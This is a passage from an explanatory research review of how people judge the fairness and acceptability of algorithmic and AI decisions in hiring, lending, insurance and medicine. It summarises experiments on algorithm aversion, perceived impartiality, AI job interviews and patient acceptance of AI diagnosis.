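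Doubts about competence could also explain much of the objection. Only 7 per cent of participants chose the system when it and the doctor both had a success rate of 75 per cent, but 72 per cent chose it when its rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was unchanged. Most people would thus give up a human decision for a large enough gain, though more than a quarter still chose a doctor whose decisions would turn out badly five times as often. In a version where each participant rated only one decision-maker, the higher success rate made no detectable difference to ratings of permissibility, even though everyone read that doctors averaged 75 per cent. A better record may help a machine mainly when people have to choose directly between it and a human.

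### Weighing only consequences

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, trace the objection to how people think algorithms decide. They propose that people expect an algorithm to maximise, choosing whatever gives the best expected result on some predefined measure. This resembles consequentialism, the moral theory that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. Many people think that rules such as "do no harm" or "tell the truth" also matter, and they may object to a decision-maker that would break such rules to get a better overall result.

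About 700 people each considered one of seven decisions by a health insurer, such as setting premiums or choosing which customers should receive advertisements. For every decision, participants thought an algorithm was more likely than an employee to maximise measured outcomes, by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Another 706 people rated how likely they would be to change insurers if theirs started using an algorithm. On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), their average answer was 1.81 for sending advertisements but 3.38 for deciding whether to cover a prescribed medicine. People minded the algorithm more when they felt that a decision involved right and wrong. Dietvorst and Bartels found the same pattern in a separate study of choices such as whom to rescue from a flood, even after accounting for how important each decision seemed.

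The most informative experiment applied the same method to a human. In the story, the insurer needed a new person or algorithm to decide about prescriptions. Half of the 1,605 participants read that the new decision-maker would learn to weigh only measurable costs and benefits. The table shows how likely participants were to switch insurers, excluding about a hundred who misunderstood the story.

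| New decision-maker | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

People also disliked a human who was trained to decide by maximising. The same training changed their view of the algorithm less, presumably because they already expected it to maximise. When both decision-makers maximised, the gap between them was 0.42 instead of 0.81, so the expectation of maximising could explain about half of the objection to the algorithm. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people may expect an employee to keep some moral rules in mind even after such training.

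The result has other possible explanations. Participants were not told which outcomes the insurer would maximise, so they could well have assumed profits. They may have disliked an insurer putting money before patients, and would perhaps have minded less if it had maximised patients' health. The untrained employee was also the only option that kept things roughly as they were, so dislike of change could explain part of the difference.

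The explanation also overlaps with reductionism. The questions about maximising were about whether the decision-maker would consider "data alone" and only "measurable" costs and benefits, and someone worried about losing context would answer in much the same way. Dietvorst puts more stress on flexibility. In a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where he and Bartels work, he points out that people's moral rules often conflict and that which one matters most depends on the context.

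### Impartiality

People may prefer a human decision-maker even when they see AI as more impartial. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where an experienced manager would decide and one where AI would. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial), the average answer was 4.18, but 77 per cent preferred the manager.

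One participant's reason was "The machine doesn't take into account my charm", and on average participants thought they were more likely to get the job if the manager decided. People can value impartiality in general and still hope that whoever judges them will favor them.

Claudy and colleagues then asked 369 people to choose between a human they were told was biased and an impartial AI for decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. When the bias was in their favour, 63 per cent chose the human, compared with only 19 per cent when it was against them. When they did not know whether the bias would help or hurt them, 63 per cent chose the AI. The preference for humans therefore reversed when people expected bias against them or could not rule it out.

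Much of this may be strategy, because Claudy and colleagues asked participants which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to secure the job or the loan. People can choose the decision-maker most likely to say yes without thinking it fairer. The answers from people who didn't know the direction of the bias are better evidence that impartiality matters, since the human offered them no clear advantage, though they may also have wanted to avoid risk. Strategy may also explain the results of a research poster, *Consumer Preference for Algorithmic vs. Human Evaluation* (2024), because weak applicants have more to gain from someone who can make an exception. Loan applicants with strong cases leaned more towards an algorithm, and among rental applicants a preference for consistency over flexibility accounted for the same tendency.

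The reversal also depends on how clearly people expect bias. In a third experiment, 318 people imagined that others in their profession either respected them or looked down on them. An AI interviewer was chosen by 19 per cent of those who imagined being respected and 41 per cent of those who imagined being looked down on, so most people still wanted the human even when they had reason to expect prejudice. This experiment is probably closer to ordinary life, because real applicants usually have hints of prejudice and are seldom told that the manager is biased.

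Other research in medicine and education has similar findings. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, by Bigman, Yam and colleagues, links the appeal of algorithms to worry about biased doctors. *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* reports that college students thought AI graders were fairer than teachers, apparently because they saw the AI's grading as more transparent.

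### Less outrage is not more fairness

If people see machines as impartial, they may also react differently when a machine discriminates. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, adapted the case of an Amazon recruiting tool that penalised women's applications. Participants read that either a personnel specialist or a self-learning algorithm had systematically given women lower scores. Among 770 people, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm (d = −0.42). Participants also saw the algorithm as less motivated by prejudice, and this belief accounted for the whole difference in outrage. A first sample of 240 had not shown a reliable difference, so Bigman and colleagues enlarged it. Five further experiments on race, age and sex did find a reliable difference, including one in Britain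 with about 1,500 people (d = −0.26).

People can be less outraged by an algorithm's decision than by a person's and still think it unfair. Outrage is anger at a wrong, and it depends heavily on the motive people see behind it. Fairness concerns the procedure and its result, and a procedure can be unfair without anyone meaning harm. In an earlier experiment with the same story, participants rated the algorithm's scoring as strongly discriminatory, at 80 out of 100 compared with 89 for the specialist's, but they mostly thought that the algorithm had less of a motive.

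Outrage and perceived fairness can move in opposite directions. In the Toronto loan experiment, fairness ratings fell further for the statistical model than for the analyst when all the mistakes affected women. Bigman and colleagues expected people to be angrier at first with a company that used an algorithm to screen applications, but expected their anger to rise less after discrimination. They therefore measured outrage and fairness separately.

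They also found that companies got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. This suggests that both blame and praise depend on intentions, since people who simply thought algorithms were fairer would have no obvious reason to withhold credit. Participants were also less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm. Lower outrage may therefore reduce the pressure to correct an unfair system.

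People sometimes see machines as prejudiced, however. In the conference poster *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) report four studies, with 1,252 participants, in which people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had discriminated in the same way. Bigman worked on both projects, and their conflicting results suggest that how people attribute motives depends on details researchers have not yet identified.

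### What better systems would change

Objections about missing information have the best chance of fading, as systems take in more of the context that Newman and colleagues' participants expected an algorithm to lose. Objections about a machine's lack of agency could fade too, since Bigman and Gray measured perceived agency partly by whether the machine could communicate, plan and think things through, and current systems do all three. But these improvements will matter only if people notice them. Telling students what an algorithm would look for did not make it seem fairer, and a higher success rate helped only when participants had to choose between the system and a doctor.

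Greater accuracy would not weaken the objection to maximising in the same way, because a more effective algorithm would still pursue a single target. Changing that would require a different way of deciding, and Dietvorst and Bartels doubt that anyone could write down all the moral rules such a system should respect. Greater accuracy would also not give people a reason to think that a machine feels compassion, although the evidence that they require this is mixed.

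Better systems might eventually meet the demand for respect if people want decisions that take account of their particular circumstances, but not if they want another person to have spent time on their case. Applicants who rely on their charm will also continue to prefer a recruiter, perhaps more strongly as the software becomes harder to sway.

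## How do job applicants react to automated hiring?

In surveys, most people say they do not want a machine to decide who gets hired. But in the largest experiment with real applicants, most of those who could choose between a human interviewer and an AI chose the AI. Stated preferences (what people say they want) can differ from revealed preferences (what their choices suggest they want) because people misjudge what they would do, or because the two concern different things, as here, where the surveys were about who makes the hiring decision and the applicants' choice was about who interviews them.

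### What people say

In Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), a survey of American adults, 71 per cent opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions and 7 per cent favoured it. Fewer opposed letting AI review applications, with 41 per cent against and 28 per cent in favour. Two thirds said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

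Among people who would not want to apply, 44 per cent said their reason was that AI would miss the human side of applicants or that they simply preferred a person. Only 3 per cent mentioned bias. Of all respondents, 47 per cent thought AI would be better than humans at treating applicants alike, and 15 per cent thought it would be worse. But 44 per cent thought it would be worse at seeing potential in someone who doesn't quite fit the job description. This resembles the concern about lost context that Newman and colleagues describe.

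Sixty-one per cent of respondents had heard nothing about employers using AI in hiring. Of these, 71 per cent would not want to apply to such employers, compared with 52 per cent of those who had heard a lot. Job seekers now have more experience with AI hiring. In the online sample of *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), three quarters said an AI had already evaluated them.

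Even so, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in June 2025, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). A year later, it was 52 per cent (Pew Research Center, 2026). The survey questions were not about hiring, so the answers are weak evidence of what people now think about automated hiring.

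In *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023), participants in four online experiments imagined being a job applicant. They rated hiring by an algorithm as less fair than hiring by a human, whether or not the human had an algorithm's help. The gap remained even when the result was in their favour. This conflicts with *For Me or Against Me?*, in which people who got bad news rated AI as fairer than a human. Lavanchy and colleagues think applicants may doubt that an algorithm can recognise what is unique about them.

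### An experiment with an AI interviewer

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied people applying for real jobs through PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines that paid about $280 to $435 a month. The researchers randomly divided the 67,056 eligible applications received between March and June 2025 into three groups. An AI voice agent interviewed applicants in the first group (40,103 applications), human recruiters interviewed those in the second (13,557), and applicants in the third (13,396) could choose between the two.

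A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. The AI and the recruiters used the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics such as work experience and willingness to commute, and both could ask follow-up questions. The AI began each call by telling the applicant that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer the applicant a job.

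Humans made every hiring decision in all three groups, so the experiment shows how applicants react to being interviewed by a machine, but not to having a machine decide whether to hire them. The company also used an automatic score, based on how much detail people gave in their online applications, to screen out some applicants before the interview. This screening was closer to an automated decision, but it happened before the random assignment, so the experiment cannot show how applicants felt about it.

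| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Accepted the offer, if they received one | 93.6% | 92.1% |
| Would recommend the company to a friend (out of 10) | 8.84 | 8.97 |
| Reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants who had an AI interviewer were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer and 17 per cent more likely to be in the job a month after starting. Most of the gain in retention came from the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, the share still employed after a month rose only from 56.5 to 60.1 per cent.

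The AI's interviews may have led to more offers because they were more informative. Half of them covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. But the recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and may have judged those differently from their own. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

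Applicants showed little sign of minding the AI. The small difference in how many accepted an offer and the difference in willingness to recommend the company could both be due to chance. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to but rated the two kinds of interview as about equally fair. This agrees with the German experiment by Kern and colleagues, in which the fairness gap disappeared when a human made the final decision.

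The fall in reported discrimination is uncertain because only 22 people in the human group reported any, and only 14 per cent of the applicants invited to take the survey completed it. Applicants who quit the interview because they disliked the AI were probably less likely to respond. In the transcripts of AI interviews, about 5 per cent of applicants refused to continue talking to an AI, and technical failures affected another 7 per cent.

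The results are also limited to one company, one country and one type of job, as the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company.

### Why applicants chose the AI

In the third group, 78 per cent of those who made a choice chose the AI. Applicants could talk to the AI whenever they liked, even straight after receiving the invitation, and in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025) Jabarian calls this one of the main reasons for their choice. Among online applicants who went on to start a job, the average wait for an interview was about half a day with the AI and nearly two days with a recruiter.

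However, the AI interview did not get applicants into work sooner, so anyone who chose it for that reason was probably mistaken. Recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to reach a decision after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days when they had conducted the interview themselves. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a recruiter.

The way the company offered the choice may also have favoured the AI. If online applicants did not choose within a certain time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to decide, which made it easy to carry on with the AI. Other applicants came to a recruitment centre in person, where a recruiter asked them which interviewer they wanted. They had less to gain from flexible scheduling and did not get the phone call, yet 69 per cent chose the AI, compared with 82 per cent of online applicants.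 The 69 per cent figure is probably the better guide to how many people prefer an AI interviewer for reasons other than scheduling, though people who apply in person may differ from those who apply online.

Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* suggests that applicants may also have chosen the AI because they saw it as more objective or because its interviews were more standardised. Women chose it slightly more often than men (80 per cent against 76), possibly because some feared prejudice from a recruiter. But fear of sexism cannot be the main reason, since most men chose the AI too.

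Applicants' opinions of AI made surprisingly little difference to whether they chose an AI interviewer for their 15-minute interview. Of those who expected AI to affect them positively at work, 77 per cent chose the AI, compared with 65 per cent of those who expected it to affect them negatively.

### What the choice reveals to an employer

Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on the tests. They averaged 3.14 on a six-level English scale, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a recruiter, and 47.5 out of 100 for analytical skills, compared with 49.8. An employer could therefore treat the choice as information about an applicant.

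Suppose that half of all applicants are strong, and that 70 per cent of the strong ones and 86 per cent of the weak ones choose the AI. Overall, 78 per cent would choose it, as in the Philippines. Strong applicants would make up 68 per cent of those who ask for a human, but only 45 per cent of those who choose the AI. An employer who knew this would have a reason to favour anyone who asked for a human, even before the interview.

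Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi used data from the experiment to model what would happen if employers took applicants' choice of interviewer into account, as summarised in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. If employers ignore the choice, applicants gain from picking the interviewer who suits them, but employers end up with more poor matches. If employers use the choice without applicants knowing, they hire more accurately, which helps strong applicants and harms weak ones. If both sides know that the choice matters, weak applicants are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. Combining human and AI screening produced the best overall result.

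These results come from a model, so they depend on its assumptions about how applicants and employers behave. In the experiment, recruiters who handled online applications could not see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it. If employers began to hold choosing the AI against applicants, some who prefer it would presumably ask for a human instead, hoping to make a better impression. The share choosing the AI would then no longer show how many people prefer it.

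### Recorded interviews and assessment by AI

Other applicants have been much less willing to take part in automated hiring. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four real jobs to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview, and only about a quarter completed it. The study had no human interview for comparison, so the length of the interview may have put people off more than the AI did.

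Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, separated the format of an interview from who assesses it. In 2024 they advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. One group only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85 per cent did. Of the 94 applicants invited to a live video call with a person, 68 per cent took part. Most of the others had to record answers to five questions with no interviewer present, and 40 per cent did.

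Invitations to the recorded interview stated whether AI or the hiring team would assess the answers. Half of these applicants had to record video and the other half only sound. Adjusted for the type of job, the completion rates were roughly:

| | Hiring team assesses | AI assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Audio recording | 44% | 42% |
| Video recording | 39% | 36% |

Assessment by AI lowered completion by only about 3 percentage points on average, which could be due to chance, although the data do not rule out a drop of up to about 7 points. Having to record the interview had a much larger effect. Applicants may have wanted a person to talk to without much minding who judged their answers. Those who would have minded an AI assessor may also have already dropped out because of the recorded format. Adding AI assessment to a live interview might have a larger effect, but Avery and colleagues did not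 test that combination.

To find out why people dropped out, researchers described either a recorded or a live interview to 606 people with suitable skills. Those who read about the recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35 per cent of applicants, compared with 21 per cent for the live interview, so they expected more competition. They also rated the recorded interview as less fair (6.64 out of 10, against 7.84) and said they were less likely to complete it (8.01 against 8.77).

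Each additional point of perceived fairness was associated with 0.38 points more willingness to complete the interview. The 1.2-point gap in fairness could therefore account for about 0.46 points, or 60 per cent, of the 0.76-point gap in willingness. Like other mediation analyses, this one cannot prove that perceived fairness caused the difference, but it is one of the few results that link a fairness rating to a behaviour researchers have also observed among real applicants.

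Applicants' reactions poorly predicted how the software would treat them. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Yet the AI scored women higher, relative to other candidates, than did the professional recruiters who assessed the same answers. The AI's scores also generally predicted candidates' success in the job market over the following year at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores.

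Expected competition matters even before people apply. Bana and Boudreau (2023), in *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, emailed 4,534 students at an American university to recommend short-term jobs. Some emails stated that an AI algorithm had picked the student, some that the employer had, and some gave no source. Both statements were true, because employers had chosen keywords and software had matched those keywords to students' online profiles. On average, 8.2 per cent of students clicked on the job. Mentioning AI lowered this by 2.3 percentage points, a fall of more than a quarter, while mentioning the employer made no difference.

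A later version of the study, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, links the fall to students' expectations about competition, how well the job would suit them and what information the AI had used. Students who think software sent the same email to hundreds of others have a practical reason to ignore it, even if they have nothing against AI.

### Acceptance or need?

Differences in the questions explain part of the conflict between the Pew survey and the Philippine experiment. Pew asked about AI that makes hiring decisions or helps to make them, whereas applicants in the Philippines knew that a recruiter would decide. A young American could therefore oppose automated hiring decisions and still choose an AI interviewer for a call-centre job. The people differed too. Most of the Philippine applicants were in their twenties, and 47 per cent of those surveyed expected AI to affect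 them positively at work, while 19 per cent expected it to affect them negatively.

What people do also depends on what it costs them. Choosing the AI in the Philippines cost applicants nothing they could see and got them an interview sooner. Ignoring an email about a short-term job costs a student very little, and there the mention of AI put people off. Refusing a recorded interview means giving up a chance of a job. Avery and colleagues describe the decision to go ahead with an interview as a simple condition:

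p × V − c ≥ o

Here p is the chance of getting the job, V is its value, c is the burden of the interview, including any sense that it is unfair, and o is the value of the person's other options. Suppose the job is worth 100 units and the chance of getting it is 10 per cent, so p × V is 10. Two applicants dislike the recorded interview equally, so c is 6 for both, which leaves 4. The applicant with an o of 5 drops out, and the one with an o of 1 goes ahead. An employer who counts completed interviews would conclude that the second applicant accepts the procedure, although both object to it equally.

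One young woman in the Pew survey said she would apply to an employer that used AI because she would need the job, adding, "It's not like I have much of a choice." Another 14 per cent of those willing to apply said that AI would not stop them or did not matter to them, which could reflect either indifference or resignation. People with lower incomes were more likely than those with high incomes to say they would not want to apply. They are presumably the least able to turn down a chance of work, so they may be more likely than others to apply despite objecting to AI.

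There is little direct evidence that applicants continue with automated hiring because they need the job. If they did, those with better options should drop out more often. In the follow-up experiment by Avery and colleagues, people who expected more interview offers or higher pay elsewhere were no less willing to complete a recorded interview, though the experiment involved no real job. Among the real applicants, 36 per cent of those with at least 14 years' experience completed the recorded interview, compared with 40 per cent overall. Experienced people do not always have better options, but the gap would probably be larger if need were the main reason for continuing.

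Needing work also cannot easily explain why applicants in the Philippines chose the AI interviewer, because they could have got the same job through the human interviewer. Their choice is therefore better evidence of a preference than their decision to apply, or the fact that more than nine in ten applicants accepted the offers they received. But it doesn't show whether they would accept a hiring decision made by an AI, because they were choosing only an interviewer. To test that, an employer would have to let applicants choose between a recruiter and an AI that makes the final decision, with equally quick replies from both.

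## How do borrowers and patients judge automated decisions?

Patients have more reason to want an accurate diagnosis than borrowers have to want an accurate prediction of whether they will repay. Even bad news can lead a patient to the right treatment. A borrower mostly wants the money, and if the bank correctly predicts that she won't repay, the bank benefits more obviously than she does. People should therefore welcome a more accurate system more readily in medicine than in lending, unless they object to something other than mistakes.

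### Judging one person by other people's records

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked people in Britain to judge automated decisions about fictional individuals. In the five scenarios, a computer system refused someone a personal loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, moved a passenger off an overbooked flight, or froze a bank account on suspicion of money laundering. All five scenarios ended badly for the individual because people are most likely to want an explanation after a bad result. Participants saw either one of four kinds of explanation or none.

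| Kind of explanation | What it gives | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How much each fact counted for or against the person | Existing debts: minus 7 |
| Sensitivity | What would have changed the result | With £2,000 more income, he would have got the loan |
| Case-based | The most similar earlier case | A similar driver had an accident in the following year |
| Demographic | Results for people in the same categories | 1.5 per cent of women have had their accounts frozen |

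In the first of three studies, 19 people each thought aloud as they went through 15 cases. One complained, "This is just simply reducing a human being to a percentage." Others objected that the system judged a person by the behaviour of strangers. One thought it should consider a loan applicant's own ability to repay, not the characteristics of people who had defaulted.

A lender can't fully meet that demand, since any estimate of someone's ability to repay depends on what earlier borrowers did. A loan officer who distrusts applicants with large debts is also generalising from other people. Participants might have accepted such generalising from an officer, but Binns and colleagues included no human decisions, so their study does not measure a difference in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions.

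Participants accepted some predictions. One accepted the refusal of a loan to a man with existing debts, reasoning that he had already shown he could not pay. People were more willing to accept a refusal when the applicant could have done something differently, such as asking for a smaller loan, and less willing when the refusal depended on sex or place of birth. Some thought fairness did not apply to a computer that was only following instructions.

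One participant felt there was no "sense of negotiation", which suggests a lack of voice. The researchers had dropped a standard question about whether people could express their views, partly because it made little sense for a computer-based decision. The ratings therefore leave out something participants raised themselves.

In the second study, 325 people online saw a series of cases with either one kind of explanation throughout or none. The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair the decisions seemed. In the third study, 65 people saw the same applicant rejected by four lenders or insurers, each of which gave a different kind of explanation. Case-based explanations seemed less fair than the others, especially when compared with explanations of what would have changed the result. A borrower who applies to one bank sees only one kind of explanation, as in the second study,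 so the difference may rarely matter in practice, though someone who tries several lenders could notice it.

In *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, Xu and Qi found that customers generally preferred decisions by human loan officers to those by algorithms, because they saw the officers as more humane and trustworthy. They were more willing to accept an algorithm when they found its decision process easier to understand.

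### Approval and rejection

Two borrowers can disagree about whether their bank is fair because one got a loan and the other didn't. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured this effect of outcome favourability among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The decision was whether to grant a worker a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. As in a loan decision, a system examines a person's record and grants or withholds something valuable.

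The researchers told 579 workers that an algorithm had checked their work history and either passed or failed them. The result was random, but the workers did not learn this until the end, so they answered believing they had something to lose. Before getting the result, they saw the algorithm's error rates for different groups. Half saw rates of about 6 per cent for every group. The others saw rates of 2.6 per cent for men and 10.7 per cent for women, and 0.7 per cent for white people and at least 5.8 per cent for every other racial group.

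Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.03 points less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed (about 0.7 standard deviations). Seeing unequal error rates lowered the rating by 0.40 points (about 0.3 standard deviations). The effect of failing was about twice the gap between the analyst and the statistical model in the Toronto loan experiment, so a person's own result may matter more than who or what decides.

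The error rates did not show whether the mistakes helped or harmed each group, which may have weakened the effect of bias. Workers who had expected to fail and did gave the lowest ratings, although one might expect them to find the result deserved. Wang and colleagues suggest that these workers distrusted the algorithm from the start. One woman over 54 wrote that her age and sex both put her at a disadvantage.

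Workers with more than a bachelor's degree gave nearly the same rating whether they passed or failed, but there were only 70 of them. Fairness ratings showed no detectable difference when people learned that staff would consider each case after the algorithm.

Wang and colleagues also had no human decision-maker for comparison, so their results cannot show whether the fairness gap changes with the outcome. Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Thumbs Up or Down*, came closer to testing this in ten studies. In most of them, participants learned that either a person or an algorithm had accepted or rejected their application, for example for a loan or a membership, and then rated the company. Accepted customers rated the company higher, and were more likely to recommend it, when a person had made the decision. Rejected customers rated it about the same in both cases, although managers had predicted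 that customers would mind an algorithm more when it rejected them.

*How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, the researchers' summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains this by how people assign credit and blame. Applicants like to think they succeeded because they are special, which is easier to believe when a person approved them than when an algorithm processed their numbers. After a rejection, they protect their self-esteem by blaming the decision-maker. Either is easy to blame, because they can call a human biased or complain that an algorithm ignored what is unique about them.

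Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, finds this ironic. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?*, he says that approval by an objective algorithm should be better evidence of merit than approval by a person, but people did not seem to see it that way.

In one of the studies, a country club accepted every applicant. Applicants liked the club about equally whether the reviewer was a person called Sam or an algorithm called Sam with a cartoon face, but they liked it less when the reviewer was a robot. A name and a face don't make an algorithm better at assessing applicants, so people may be responding to superficial signs of a human. Having an employee passively oversee the algorithm did little to improve reactions. When the company did not reveal who had decided, customers reacted as if a person had, which gives companies a reason not to disclose automation.

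### Why rejections are not enough

The difference between approval and rejection creates two problems for surveys that describe only rejections. Low fairness ratings may be mostly a response to the bad result, and without a matching human decision there is no way to tell. Even with one, the survey estimates the gap only for people who are rejected. The average gap among all applicants is:

average gap = a × (gap among approved) + (1 − a) × (gap among rejected)

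Suppose that borrowers rate a human decision 0.6 points higher than an automated one if they get the loan, but rate the two equally if they don't. If the bank approves 70 per cent of applicants, the average gap is 0.42 points. The gap a survey finds would therefore depend on whether it asks about approvals, rejections or both.

These numbers are invented, and Yalcin and colleagues measured people's opinions of the company rather than how fair they found the decision. A borrower may be less flattered by an algorithm's approval but still think it fair. Experiments on fairness have produced conflicting results. *For Me or Against Me?* supports the idea that people judge machines relatively favorably for rejections, but Newman and colleagues' comparison of promotions and layoffs does not.

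Clajus and Stricker (2026) compared human and AI communication in debt collection in a study of 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Participants saw human contact as fairer and AI as more efficient, and trusted them equally. Human contact aroused more empathy but also stronger feelings of stigma, so someone behind on a loan may find a human collector fairer and still prefer not to face one. Both researchers work for a debt-collection company, which has an interest in how people react to automation.

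### The belief that a machine will miss what is particular to oneself

Rejected applicants in the studies by Yalcin and colleagues blamed algorithms for ignoring their unique attributes. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) studied this concern, which they call uniqueness neglect, in a series of experiments on medical prevention, diagnosis and treatment. A patient may think that AI treats everyone with the same symptoms alike and so will miss something about her own case.

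| Experiment | What varied or what researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Care from a human or a comparable AI | People were less likely to use the AI |
| 2 | The price of switching provider | People would pay more to switch from AI to a human than the reverse |
| 3A–3C | The accuracy of two competing providers | A more accurate provider attracted people less if it was an AI |
| 4 | Type of provider, accuracy and price together | People preferred humans when accuracy and price were equal |
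| 5 | How unique people thought they were | Those who felt more unique resisted AI more |
| 6 | Concern about uniqueness neglect | This concern helped to account for the resistance |
| 7 | AI care presented as personalised | Resistance disappeared |
| 8 | Care for someone else | Resistance disappeared |
| 9 | AI supporting a doctor's decision | Resistance disappeared |

Experiments 3A to 3C covered skin cancer screening, emergency triage (sorting patients by urgency) and pacemaker surgery. Participants compared a human provider with either an AI or a second human on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the AI or the second human. Average scores were between 4.64 and 5.25 when the AI was slightly more accurate than the human, and between 5.48 and 5.97 when it was much more accurate. Participants therefore preferred the more accurate AI to the human, but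 less strongly than they preferred a more accurate human to a less accurate one.

Two researchers objected in a published commentary that people clearly did not resist an AI that outperformed humans. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed people always refuse AI. They said patients place some value on having a human provider, but better accuracy or a lower price can outweigh it.

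In Experiment 4, participants chose among human and AI providers with accuracy rates of 81, 84 or 87 per cent and prices of $20, $40 or $60. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much each feature affected a provider's appeal. Being an AI instead of a human lowered it by 29.78 units on average, while accuracy counted for 26.54 units and price for 2.24. If the accuracy figure covers the whole range from 81 to 87 per cent, an AI had to be nearly seven percentage points more accurate than a human to be equally appealing.

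However, people differed widely. The figure for the type of provider had a standard deviation of 52.23, almost twice its average. If these values follow a bell curve, about 28 per cent of participants preferred the AI even at equal accuracy and price.

Concern about uniqueness neglect can make it reasonable to turn down a machine that is more accurate on average. Suppose a doctor is right 84 per cent of the time and a machine 87 per cent. If a patient thinks her case is unusual enough to lower the machine's accuracy by 5 points but not the doctor's, she expects the machine to be right 82 per cent of the time and should choose the doctor. But this belief cannot be true of every patient, because a machine that averages 87 per cent cannot do worse than that for all of them.

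Experiment 7 is better evidence for this explanation than experiment 6, which only measured people's concern, but the word "personalised" may have sounded like better care.

In experiment 8 by Longoni and colleagues, resistance to automated care disappeared when people judged care for someone else. If the same holds for fairness, experiments with observers could understate how much the people subject to automated decisions object to them. But the researchers measured acceptance, through choices, prices and willingness to use care, rather than perceived fairness.

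### Patients' acceptance of AI diagnosis and triage

Medical AI has improved since those experiments, and good performance still matters a great deal to patients in newer studies. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run with 3,000 American adults around the end of 2024. Participants imagined having a rash and chose between pairs of visits to a medical facility. In every visit, a booth took a photograph and an AI gave an initial diagnosis, but other features varied.

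| Feature of the visit | Change in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, not worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist, not worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, not worse | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | +18.4 |
| Training data that represent the US population, instead of no information | +11.9 |
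| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | +7.8 |

Wadley, in *The algorithm will see you now?*, a university article about the study, reports that performance mattered more to participants than having a clinician present. This is true when comparing the whole range of performance, which starts with an AI that is worse than a general practitioner. But improving an AI from the level of a general practitioner to above that of a specialist adds only 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence does. If the effects add up, people would on average choose a clinician plus an AI at a general practitioner's level over an AI that is better than a specialist but used without a clinician. Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, warns that clinicians will not always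 be available to be present.

The experiment can't show how many people would choose a visit without AI, since every visit included it. Participants were no less likely to choose a system trained mostly on data from wealthy white men than one whose training wasn't described. They may have assumed the worst when given no information, or not realised that an AI trained mostly on white patients could be worse at recognising rashes on darker skin.

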